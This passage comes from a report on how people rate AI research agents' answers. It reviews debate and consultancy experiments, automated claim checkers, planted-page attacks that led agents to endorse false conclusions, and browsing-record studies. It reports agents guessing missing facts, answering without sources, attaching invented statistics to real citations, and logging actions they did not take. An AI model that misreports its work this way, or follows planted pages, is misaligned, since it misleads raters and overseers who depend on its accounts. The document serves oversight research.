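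That assumption holds only if the opponent finds the flaw, tries to win, and can prove the flaw to the judge. The judge also has to keep reading until the opponent has replied.

Any of these conditions can fail. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that AI debaters often concede when they have to defend the wrong answer. This makes judges look more accurate than they would be against a determined liar. Michael and colleagues describe a different failure in earlier physics debates between people. A debater could defend a wrong answer with an argument so long that neither side could say which step was mistaken, although both knew the argument was wrong.

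### What a verified quote proves

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, software compared every quotation with the source text and marked it "verified" if the words matched exactly and "unverified" otherwise. The researchers told judges to trust only the verified quotations.

A verified quote proves only that the words appear in the text, not that they are true or that they mean the same thing in context. A debater could quote a figure for cyclists from the county's report on Harnwick as if it covered all injuries, and the judge would have to rely on the opponent to quote the heading above it.

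Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotes with an AI judge. The judge's accuracy fell when debaters had to argue without quotes. It was highest when they gave only quotes, because the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. This fits DeepMind's finding that quoted evidence helped raters while the AI's reasoning did not. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find a list of quotes alone unnatural to read.

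AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite the instructions. A rating project could avoid this by removing such quotes before the judge sees them.

### The usual comparison

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system or person argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

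*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. That includes a rater who has a browsing agent's report and no opposing argument. But browsing agents aren't told to defend a wrong answer half the time, as consultants are, so consultancy is a harsher test than ordinary rating. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case.

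### Experiments with human judges

The early results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to questions about it. Reading one argument for each answer didn't make judges more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments, but judges were still about as accurate without any arguments as with them.

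Michael and colleagues got a better result with questions from the same collection. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. When people argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, but the difference wasn't significant.

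The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team developed consultancy about four months after it began collecting debates. But judges had more practice by then, which should have favored consultancy.

The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored each judge as follows:

$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05t$$

Here p is the final probability the judge gave the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three settings, where on average they would have scored better by ignoring the arguments. This rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since a judge who gives one answer 95% loses 0.07 if it is right but 4.32 if it is wrong.

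The researchers also reviewed the sessions that judges got wrong, roughly two dozen debates and as many consultancies. In 52% of those consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of those debates, the honest debater left out important evidence. Judges overlooked a clear argument in 38% of those debates and stopped after a single round in 25%, before either side could answer the other.

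Khan and colleagues showed that debates between AI systems can work too. They used GPT-4-Turbo and selected the most persuasive of 16 versions of each argument. The researchers trained and tested 21 judges, who then answered questions about similar stories after three rounds of argument. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting them question the debaters made no difference. When they could not question the debaters, the judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their answers, and 94% of those answers were right.

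*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used real claims about COVID-19 instead of stories. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks do. Half of the 68 people recruited held mainstream views about the disease, and half were skeptics who believed it was man-made and that masks and vaccines didn't work. GPT-4o argued both sides. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it barely changed, going from 61.4% to 60.0%.

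The ten-point gap between the final scores probably overstates the benefit of debate. The researchers ran the consultancies first, then chose 51 of the same people for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These people knew little more than the full group at the start, but they had already had practice and may have been better at following an argument.

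The newest of these experiments is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger flight. Human judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. With consultancy, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages also imply only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the difference between the final scores could be due to chance.

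| Experiment | What judges saw of the source | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both studies | The whole text, for 90 seconds | No clear benefit | Same task without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues, people arguing | Quotations | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 arguing | Quotations | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
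| Khan and colleagues | Quotations | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with no help |
| Rahman and colleagues | What the debaters cited | 70% | 60% with consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | The arguments only | 58% | 49% with consultancy |

### Why the results differ

Judges' access to the source probably matters most. Parrish and colleagues gave judges 90 seconds with the full text, and the judges may have learned more from that than from the arguments. In the other experiments on stories, judges relied entirely on the debaters for information about the text.

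Research with AI judges supports this explanation. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debates in which the judge was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy, but according to Carro and colleagues, it did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge. In Carro and colleagues' own tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain from debate.

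A rater of browsing agents is somewhere between these situations, because the pages are available but there isn't time to read them all. Debate is most likely to help with long or technical sources, and least likely with a short page that the rater could read directly.

The debaters' skill also matters. Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as much as the human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition. The debaters in Khan and colleagues' study argued better, partly because the researchers had selected the debaters' most persuasive arguments.

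With an AI judge, that selection had opposite effects in the two procedures. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This is encouraging because selecting answers for approval can favor convincing errors, and an opponent might reverse that effect. But the debaters were models trained to be honest, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would hold for deceptive ones.

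The number of rounds doesn't fully explain why some debate experiments worked better than others. The earliest experiment may have failed because a debater in a one-round debate can lie without having to answer for it, but it still failed with a second round. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds. Human judges need at least one round of replies, but there is no good evidence that they need a long debate.

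The choice of comparison can change the conclusion altogether. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it and 37% of the time when the consultant argued against it. (These figures combine results that Rahman and colleagues report separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge.) If a single AI adviser is right a share q of the time, the judge's accuracy should be about

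$$0.84q + 0.37(1-q)$$

Judges with a single adviser would do worse than the 70% they achieved with debate only if the adviser were right less than about 70% of the time. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, judges would be right about 79% of the time, which is better than with debate. This calculation assumes that judges would react to a good adviser as they did to these consultants, which is doubtful, but it shows how much the comparison depends on making the consultant wrong half the time.

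The kind of error matters as well as average accuracy. If judges in debates are 70% accurate whether the agent's answer is right or wrong, they approve 30% of its wrong answers, compared with 63% in consultancy, but reject 30% of its right answers, compared with 16%. Debate is therefore a better choice where a false approval does much more harm than a false rejection, or where the agent is often wrong.

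### Debate on the open web

In the story experiments, both debaters had read the same short text and accepted it as the final authority. Debaters on the web have no such text. Each can search for pages that support its side, including pages planted to spread a false claim.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which the judge gets verified evidence. Otherwise, they warn, a dishonest debater could make up a different version of the story. On the web, the debater may be able to cite a false version that someone has already published. Software can verify that the page contains the quoted words, but the debaters will then argue about whether the page is reliable.

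An opponent can help with that argument. If one side quotes Safer Harnwick's press release, the other can find the local newspaper's report that the group campaigned for the lower limit. The rater then benefits from lateral reading without doing the search. But somebody still has to judge the newspaper as a source, and a dishonest debater can attack a good source as easily as an honest debater can attack a bad one.

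An opponent's failure to challenge a claim is also weaker evidence for that claim on the web. If both debaters have read the same story, an unchallenged claim is probably accurate. But if neither has read more than a few dozen web pages, the opponent may have missed the evidence against the claim. Its silence is then no stronger evidence than a rater's own unsuccessful search of the same quality.

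Under one strict rule, judges give no credit to evidence they can't see. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which covers mathematics, comes close to this. It instructs the judge to count a solution as wrong if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the debater might have invented the result. A web debate can't require proofs, but the rater could disregard any factual claim that comes without a passage and a working link.

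Of these human studies, the COVID-19 experiment comes closest to a web debate. Rahman and colleagues collected sources through Google beforehand and gave the debaters both reliable pages and misinformation. To find enough misinformation, the researchers often had to search unreliable sites deliberately, which a debater with live search could also do. GPT-4o expanded the short extracts from the search results. The researchers say they took care to keep these expansions faithful to the pages, but the judges couldn't open the pages to check.

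Other experiments use evidence from the web with an AI judge. In *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), two AI debaters argued for and against 500 real claims, using evidence that software had already retrieved. With GPT-4o as the judge, debate was right on 57.4% of claims. A single GPT-4o was right on 52.2%, but two cooperating copies were right on 57.0%, so arguing was hardly better than working together. (The debaters were a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, which may have held debate back.)

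Better evidence raised accuracy much more, to 75.8% when the debaters used the evidence that human fact-checkers had relied on. A project with a limited budget should therefore improve the search before it adds a debate.

He and colleagues also found that hearing two sides can make a judge see a controversy that isn't there. An untrained judge based on Llama 3.1 wrongly chose "conflicting evidence" 26.2% of the time after debates, compared with 12.6% when it worked alone. Training it on example debates reduced the rate to 1.5%. Human raters could make the same mistake, since a debate always presents two sides, even when one has almost no evidence.

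In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two agents search for evidence during their discussion, one on the live web and the other in a collection of Wikipedia articles. After each round, both can write new queries in response to what the other has said. Accuracy was up to 5.5% higher than in an earlier system that retrieved its evidence only once. But the agents have no assigned sides and are instructed to reach a consensus, so if both find the same misleading story and agree on it, neither has a reason to object.

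Two related systems also have AI agents argue opposing sides. In *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the agents for and against a claim each start with their own evidence, and the AI judge can add rounds. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) describes an advocate and a skeptic that must quote their sources word for word. This arrangement identified 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for an ordinary debate among AI agents. The higher rate is useful only if the additional claims really are doubtful, which the percentages alone don't measure.

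An AI system makes the final decision in all four of these, so they give no direct evidence about human raters. The experiments with human judges had no live search. The idea that a debate between browsing agents would help a rater is therefore still a guess, though a reasonable one for questions about missing evidence.

### A debate about the omitted study

A debate about the Harnwick answer is useful only if it addresses the right question. If the debaters argue over whether the sentence about the 12-town study is supported, the one who says yes should win, and the larger study may never come up. A better question is whether the answer gives a fair account of the research on lower speed limits.

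Suppose the debater arguing "no" opens with a verified quote from the study of 160 towns: "We found no reduction in injuries." The debater arguing "yes" replies that the study doesn't apply, and quotes its methods section to show that it included main roads, whereas Harnwick changed the limit only on residential streets. The first debater then quotes the study's separate result for residential streets, which also shows no reduction.

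The rater opens the study, finds the table for residential streets and confirms the figure. The answer does not describe the research fairly, so the rater decides for "no" and records the missing study. The sentence about the 12-town study keeps its "supported" label. If the table had shown a large fall on residential streets, the omission would matter much less, and the rater might have decided the other way.

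The debate turned up a study that the rater might have missed in an hour of searching, and it narrowed the disagreement to one table, but it didn't settle whether lower limits reduce injuries. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes making this narrowing the purpose of the exchange. The AI systems work together to find a simple point on which their disagreement depends, so that a weak judge can check that point without weighing two persuasive arguments.

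DeepMind tested giving raters a single AI argument for each verdict, which had no significant effect on them. In the Harnwick debate, the decisive evidence appears only in the second reply, so a project that tries debate should include replies.

Debates take too long to use on every claim. Each session in the COVID-19 experiment took about 11 minutes, so debating all 200 claims in a 200-claim report would take nearly 37 hours. It would be more practical to hold one debate about what the report omits and perhaps a few about the claims its conclusion depends on.

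If several raters read the same debate, they should vote separately. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the majority vote of small groups was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. In a separate analysis of individual answers, discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

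## Using automated checkers and the agent's browsing record

A rater has time for only a few debates per report. An automated checker, an AI system that judges whether a claim is true or supported by its source, can check every claim. Some projects use its verdicts in place of human ratings, and others use them to choose which claims people see. Both uses require knowing what kinds of mistakes the checker makes.

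### Checkers that read the cited page

The simpler kind of checker compares a claim with the page it cites. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one. For each claim in a report, a language model scores each cited source separately, giving 1 for full support, 0 for partial support or −1 for none.

Three experts scored 120 reports, and the researchers reworded the checker's instructions until its scores came close to the experts' scores. The final gap averaged 0.29 points on the two-point scale. The gap could be larger on new reports, because the researchers measured it on the same 120 reports they had used for tuning. They also compared averages for whole reports, which can hide errors because a wrongly approved claim and a wrongly rejected one cancel out.

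In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) produced a long report on 25 topics, altered about 60% of its claims, and had eight AI models judge 624 individual pairs of claims and citations. One altered claim was that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, is a finite sum, although the cited textbook says it is infinite.

The models rejected about 86% of the most subtly altered claims, such as those crediting a finding to the wrong person, and nearly all claims that plainly reversed the truth. But they also rejected 18% to 47% of the claims that the page did support, depending on the model. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the differences in their scores for judging support were within the margin of error.

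The test used only one report, and deliberate alterations may be easier to catch than an agent's natural mistakes. Still, the pattern matters for anyone who reads a checker's results. Suppose a report has 200 claims, of which 140 are supported, and a checker catches 90% of the unsupported claims but wrongly rejects 30% of the supported ones:

| | Checker approves | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
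| 140 supported claims | 98 | 42 |
| 60 unsupported claims | 6 | 54 |

Only six of the 104 approved claims are unsupported, so a rater could reasonably spend little time on them. But 42 of the 96 rejected claims are also supported. A project that published the checker's pass rate would report that 52% of the claims were supported, when the true figure is 70%.

### Checkers that run their own searches

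A checker that reads only cited pages can't judge an uncited claim or notice that a page is wrong. The other kind of checker looks for its own evidence, usually in a loop:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Search the web for evidence on one claim.
3. Read the results.
4. Judge the claim, or search again if the evidence isn't sufficient.

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published SAFE, a well-known early automated checker, in 2024. It judges each fact from search snippets, the few lines of text under each search result. Its developers said it could outperform crowd raters. SAFE agreed with 72% of the existing human labels for about 16,000 facts from AI-written biographies. The researchers then investigated 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE on 76 and with the raters on 19.

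That comparison favored SAFE, because the raters had worked from Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web. Nobody rechecked the facts SAFE and the raters agreed on, so the result doesn't measure the accuracy of either. Facts in a biography are also much easier to look up than the claims in a research report.

Huang and colleagues tested SAFE and other checkers on such claims in 2026. Their collection, DeepFact-Bench, has 621 test claims from 15 research reports. All the checkers in the table except the last one used the model GPT-4.1.

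| Checker | What it reads | Accuracy | Supported claims approved | Unsupported claims approved | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Search snippets | 52.5% | 37% | 23% | Negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | Search snippets | 55.0% | 51% | 39% | Negligible |
| SAFE | Search snippets | 55.9% | 41% | 20% | Negligible |
| FIRE | Search snippets | 58.5% | 58% | 41% | Negligible |
| SmolAgents | Web pages | 68.8% | 87% | Unclear | $0.62 |
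| GPT-Researcher | Web pages | 69.1% | 99% | 78% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | Whole documents | 76.3% | 89% | 44% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | Whole documents | 83.4% | 88% | 23% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | Whole documents | 87.2% | 92% | 20% | Not given |

(The column for unsupported claims is a calculation from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Those figures imply that about 61% of the test claims are supported, except for SmolAgents, whose figures don't fit with the others.)

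A checker that approved every claim would have scored about 61%, higher than any of the four snippet checkers. Their main mistake is rejecting true claims. The evidence for a research claim is usually spread through a document, so a snippet rarely contains it, and these checkers often label a claim "unsupported" when they find no evidence.

GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, makes the opposite mistake. It marks nearly every claim as supported, including almost four in five unsupported ones, because it counts a page as support if it is on the same subject as the claim. Letting it search more deeply raised the cost to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy.

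DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, first reads the whole report to understand the claim in context. It then searches for documents, summarizes each one, and queries each one for details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it searches again.

Those follow-up questions would matter for the Harnwick injury figure. A snippet from the county's report might contain only its title, so a snippet checker could reject the sentence even with the correct figure of 18%. A general agent might approve 38% because the report describes a fall in injuries. DeepFact-Eval's follow-up questions could include how far injuries fell on the streets with the new limit.

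The comparison gives DeepFact-Eval an advantage, however, because experts revised the benchmark's labels after reviewing evidence from SmolAgents and two versions of DeepFact-Eval. They did not review evidence from the other checkers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions could tune a benchmark to the checkers whose evidence is used.

DeepFact-Eval scored 84.6% and 82.0% on two older collections of claims that it had not helped label. These scores rose to 94.7% and 93.0% after the researchers reviewed cases where it disagreed with the labels. But they did not review the cases where it agreed, so the review could only raise its scores. The original scores are safer to use and are still good.

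Cost is the other problem. At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 200 claims would cost $232. Judging related claims in groups of ten cuts this to $42, but it nearly doubles the share of unsupported claims that the checker approves, from 23% to 44%. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor, but the savings don't justify it for a project whose main aim is to avoid false approvals.

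GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are well behind the best models of late 2026, so current checkers are probably more accurate. Some also combine the two approaches. *DailyReport* (2026) describes a checker that searches for evidence on each claim and reads it alongside the cited pages. It scores the claim's truth separately from its agreement with the citation. The checker in *CompareDR* opens the cited pages first and searches further only if necessary. It saves money by checking only claims that could change the verdict on a report.

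### Checkers and planted pages

A planted page can pass an automated support check as easily as one done by a rater. A checker that runs its own searches may find the same page or copies of it and count them as confirmation.

Most accuracy figures for checkers don't account for the risk that someone has tampered with the sources. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that researchers usually test fact-checking systems on untampered sources.

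The clearest numbers come from research agents, which search and read much as these checkers do. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several agents, including Google's, one credible-looking document with false information. None of the agents' reports endorsed the false conclusion without the document, but an average of 54.7% did when it was included. The document's rank in the search results and the addition of similar documents made little difference, while its apparent authority and style mattered more.

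In *DRNOISE* (2026), agents adopted a false conclusion from one plausible planted page, sometimes after they had retrieved decisive evidence against it.

The experiment by Zhu, Li and colleagues offers some hope for automated checkers. When the researchers showed the documents to other AI models and asked about them directly, the models consistently classed them as misleading. A checker that focuses on one claim might therefore do better than an agent that finds the same page halfway through a long search.

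*GPE* (2026) describes a test that keeps each claim and its correct verdict the same while increasing the share of planted documents among the evidence, so any fall in accuracy must come from those documents. A rating project could run a small version by writing misleading pages for a few claims with known answers and adding them to its checker's search results.

### What the browsing record adds

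A checker judges the finished text. The browsing record can reveal how the text came about:

| Question about the Harnwick answer | What the record might show |
|---|---|
| Why does it say that injuries fell by 38%? | The agent saved the right row of the county's report, then took 38% from a row about cyclists. |
| Did the agent know about the 160-town study? | It opened the study and left it out, or no search ever returned it. |
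| Where did the claim about medical costs come from? | A page whose citation got lost, or no page at all. |

The 38% figure is wrong however it got there, so the first answer wouldn't change the rating, though it would help a developer fix the agent. The second answer could help the rater, who can find the 160-town study in the list of pages if the agent opened it, instead of searching for an hour.

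Software can compare every cited address with the list of pages the agent opened, which would expose invented links. Rao and colleagues found that benchmarks for research agents test whether sources support claims but not whether the addresses exist. Hirsch and colleagues used browsing records to discard citations to pages the agent had never retrieved, and checked the rest against the text the agent had saved. Using the saved text avoided problems with paywalls and pages that had since changed.

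A record can also show that an agent did not get its answer from the web. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia. Its log contained the note "Answering using domain knowledge", and the agent had not visited any page that supported its answer.

The most reliable parts of a record are the ones that software writes automatically, such as web addresses and saved pages. An agent's description of its own work can be wrong. In a study from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, an agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two.

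Matching an answer to its record can be difficult too. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes software that checks the numbers in AI-written research papers against the agents' experiment logs. The logs can have thousands of entries, and the same value often appears for different quantities, so finding a number somewhere in the log proves little. Many raters won't be able to make this comparison at all, because released AI research systems seldom expose the records needed to check a result, according to a survey the paper cites.

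### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

When several agents work on one report, a record of what each received and wrote can show where an error entered. In Hirsch and colleagues' method, an AI judge puts each sentence an agent writes through four tests and stops at the first failure:

1. Find every passage in the agent's material that supports the sentence. If together they don't fully support it, the error is a **hallucination**.
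2. Remove the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is **uncited input reliance**.
3. Look for citations on the sentence itself. If it has none, the error is **uncited output**.
4. Keep only the passages whose sources the sentence cites. If these aren't enough to support it, the error is **insufficient citations**.

To trace a faulty sentence in the final report, the method tests the lead agent first. If the lead agent passes all four tests, the method tests the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and so on until it finds a mistake or reaches an original web page.

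Suppose one agent writes a research note on Harnwick that says injuries fell by 18%, citing the county's report, and the lead agent changes the figure to 38%. The lead agent has hallucinated. If the note already said 38%, the lead agent passes, and the method tests the agent that wrote the note.

The researchers applied the method to three open-source systems on 20 research tasks:

| System | Citation recall of final reports | Lead agent's mistake rate | Share of final errors traced to the lead agent |
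|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 92.5% | 100% |

The component that writes AI-Q's research notes had a mistake rate of 70.8%, more than twice the lead agent's, but the method traced only 14.8% of the final errors to that component. One reason is that many faulty notes never reach the report.

The method also tends to attribute errors to the lead agent, because it starts there and stops at the first mistake. If a research note contains an invented fact and the lead agent then drops the citation, the error is attributed entirely to the lead agent. The 84.7% therefore covers every faulty sentence in which the lead agent made some mistake, and fixing the lead agent would not necessarily correct them all. The instruction not to use uncited information cut the lead agent's share of the errors to 77.0%, while the share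 from the research notes rose to 23.0%.

The labels are uncertain as well. The AI judge matched human verdicts 76% of the time, but it was compared with them only on AI-Q's sentences, so nobody has measured its accuracy on the other two systems. People also found these sentences hard to judge, and a third annotator had to settle the cases where the first two disagreed.

Even so, the error types are useful because they need different fixes. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a web page, which a programmer could fix. TrajectoryKit's lead agent repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources. Both count as failures of citation recall, but the second could seriously mislead a reader.

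### Citations added after the fact

A page can support a claim even if the agent did not get the claim from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful only if the page also influenced what the system wrote. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model writes something it already knows, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then cites a page that happens to agree.

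A citation doesn't show where a claim came from if the system looked for sources only after writing the answer. The same can be true if a repair tool has changed the citation. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a tool that replaces a faulty citation with another passage, usually chosen for its similar wording, after checking that the new passage supports the claim. The repaired citation is still more useful to a reader than the faulty one.

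To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The test had three steps:

1. The model answered a question and cited a document for a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin".
2. The researchers added that phrase, with no context, to the end of a different document.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its sources.

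If the model repeated the phrase and cited the altered document for it, the researchers took this as a sign that it was only matching words. The model did this 12% of the time when the altered document was a random one, 57% when it was one the model had considered relevant but not cited, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else.

The paper's summary overstates this result by describing it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, and ordinary documents don't have stray answers pasted onto the end. A relevant document with the right phrase added may also look like a reasonable source. The 12% is better evidence of pure word matching, but it comes from one model released in 2024.

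A rater who only has to decide whether a page supports a claim can ignore when the agent read the page. If the county's report says that injuries fell by 18%, it supports that figure whether the agent read it before or after writing the sentence.

The order matters more when the rater treats the citations as a fair sample of the evidence. Suppose the agent wrote that lower speed limits reduce injuries, then searched for a study that agreed and found the study of 12 towns. That study supports the claim, but an agent that searches this way will find support for almost anything. The rater should then search for contrary evidence, however good the citation is. The order also matters to developers, because an agent that writes from memory will repeat outdated facts even when its search results contain newer ones.

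The browsing record can provide strong evidence that the agent added a citation after the fact, for example if it first opened the cited page after drafting the sentence. The record can't prove that a page influenced the answer, since an agent can open a page and ignore it. Testing for influence requires changing the page and running the agent again.

### Whether people can use these records

Few researchers have studied people reading agents' records, and their studies are small. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised an agent calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had guessed the price of a child's ticket after failing to find it, and only three participants noticed.

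The second study compared three summaries of the record. Participants caught wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the size of the gap is unreliable. But the participants' explanations suggest a cause. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

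In the third study, a fuller version of the checklist made people more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. Their confidence rose most when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 with the fuller checklist and 3.6 with the ordinary record.

Browsing records are hard to use partly because most of their content is irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues found that, in 96 records of web tasks, only 25% of the steps helped to explain or verify the answer. The rest included failed attempts, blocked pages and scrolling. Their tool, HANSEL, picks out the relevant pages, reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place, and highlights the evidence.

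Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary display for another four. On tasks they got right, HANSEL cut the average time from 168 seconds to 130. Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, not a significant difference. When the agent was wrong, participants gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their confidence again rose much more clearly than their accuracy, from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

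In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people found information in agents' records 38% faster with a new display than with an existing one. They answered questions about what the agent had done but did not have to judge whether its work was correct.

These studies compared different ways of displaying a record, except for the aquarium study, which used a single display. None compared people who had a record with people who had only the answer and its links, so they can't establish whether records make ratings more accurate. The tasks were also much shorter than producing a research report. The records that Zhang and colleagues examined averaged 12 steps and five pages, while a research agent may open hundreds of pages.

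Until someone runs that comparison, it makes little sense to give raters a full record and ask whether the agent's process was sound. A project can instead have software extract the saved passage behind each claim and list the relevant pages the agent opened but did not cite. For the Harnwick answer, that list might include the study of 160 towns.

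## Measuring raters' accuracy and spending limited checking time

Researchers can give raters passages, debates, automated checks and browsing records and still not know how often the raters' verdicts are right. Many projects instead report how often raters agree with one another, which is easier to measure but can't show that the verdicts are right.

### Why agreement can hide errors

Two raters can agree perfectly and both be wrong, as when both approve the claim that injuries in Harnwick fell 38% without opening the county's report. *Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that common agreement statistics correct for random matches between raters but aren't designed to detect systematic errors, which people make consistently.

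Adding raters helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. The crowd raters in the study by Jain and colleagues were 75.1% accurate. If five such raters made independent mistakes, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time. The study's actual majority verdicts, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right only 80.6% of the time, evidently because some sentences misled many raters at once.

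Disagreements between raters can reveal errors that some of them missed. For *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), annotators marked factual errors in 21 computer-written stories. When most annotators marked an error and one did not, that one had usually missed a real error. But comparing raters can't reveal errors that they all missed. To find those, a project needs claims with known answers.

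### Building test claims

Test claims are claims with known answers, hidden among ordinary items to measure a rater's accuracy. Crowdsourcing projects have used them for years under names such as "gold questions".

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial in which 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, received three papers, each with nine major errors inserted. The reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. Reviewers who didn't reject a paper reported fewer errors than those who did, so probably many had missed good reasons to reject it, although some may have noticed errors without reporting them.

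Huang and colleagues first studied the mistakes that research agents make and sorted them by the stage of work where they occur. They then made false test claims by altering real sentences from research reports.

| Stage | Real sentence, in brief | Altered sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | One named study reports on acquired antibiotic resistance, and another on natural resistance. | The two studies' names are swapped. |
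| Analyzing it | About one bacterial cell in 1,000 carries a resistance gene. | One cell in 300 carries it. |
| Generalizing from it | Perseverance was among the factors associated with better listening scores. | Perseverance was the primary factor. |

Whoever makes the change only has to confirm that it introduced an error, which takes much less expertise than checking an unfamiliar sentence. They still need the source, because swapping two studies creates an error only if the agent had them the right way round.

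For true test claims, the researchers chose sentences with a citation and a narrow scope, such as a single statistic. An AI system checked that the source supported each sentence, and then a person confirmed it. They avoided broad claims, such as that a method is the best available, because confirming one would mean surveying a whole field. In the Harnwick answer, the date of the new speed limit would make a good true test claim. Changing the figure in a correct sentence about an 18% fall in injuries to 38% would make a good false one.

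The planted errors should resemble real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten papers. It says the most important limitation of this method is that nobody knows how well the results carry over to natural errors. It also spread the errors evenly across categories, though some kinds may be much more common in practice.

An audit of real errors can show which kinds to plant. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a clinical expert confirmed 59 distinct errors in AI answers about heart disease. Of these, 25 were wrong numerical thresholds and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six credited a guideline with something it didn't contain. A project that planted mostly invented sources would therefore learn little about how well its raters catch the common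 errors.

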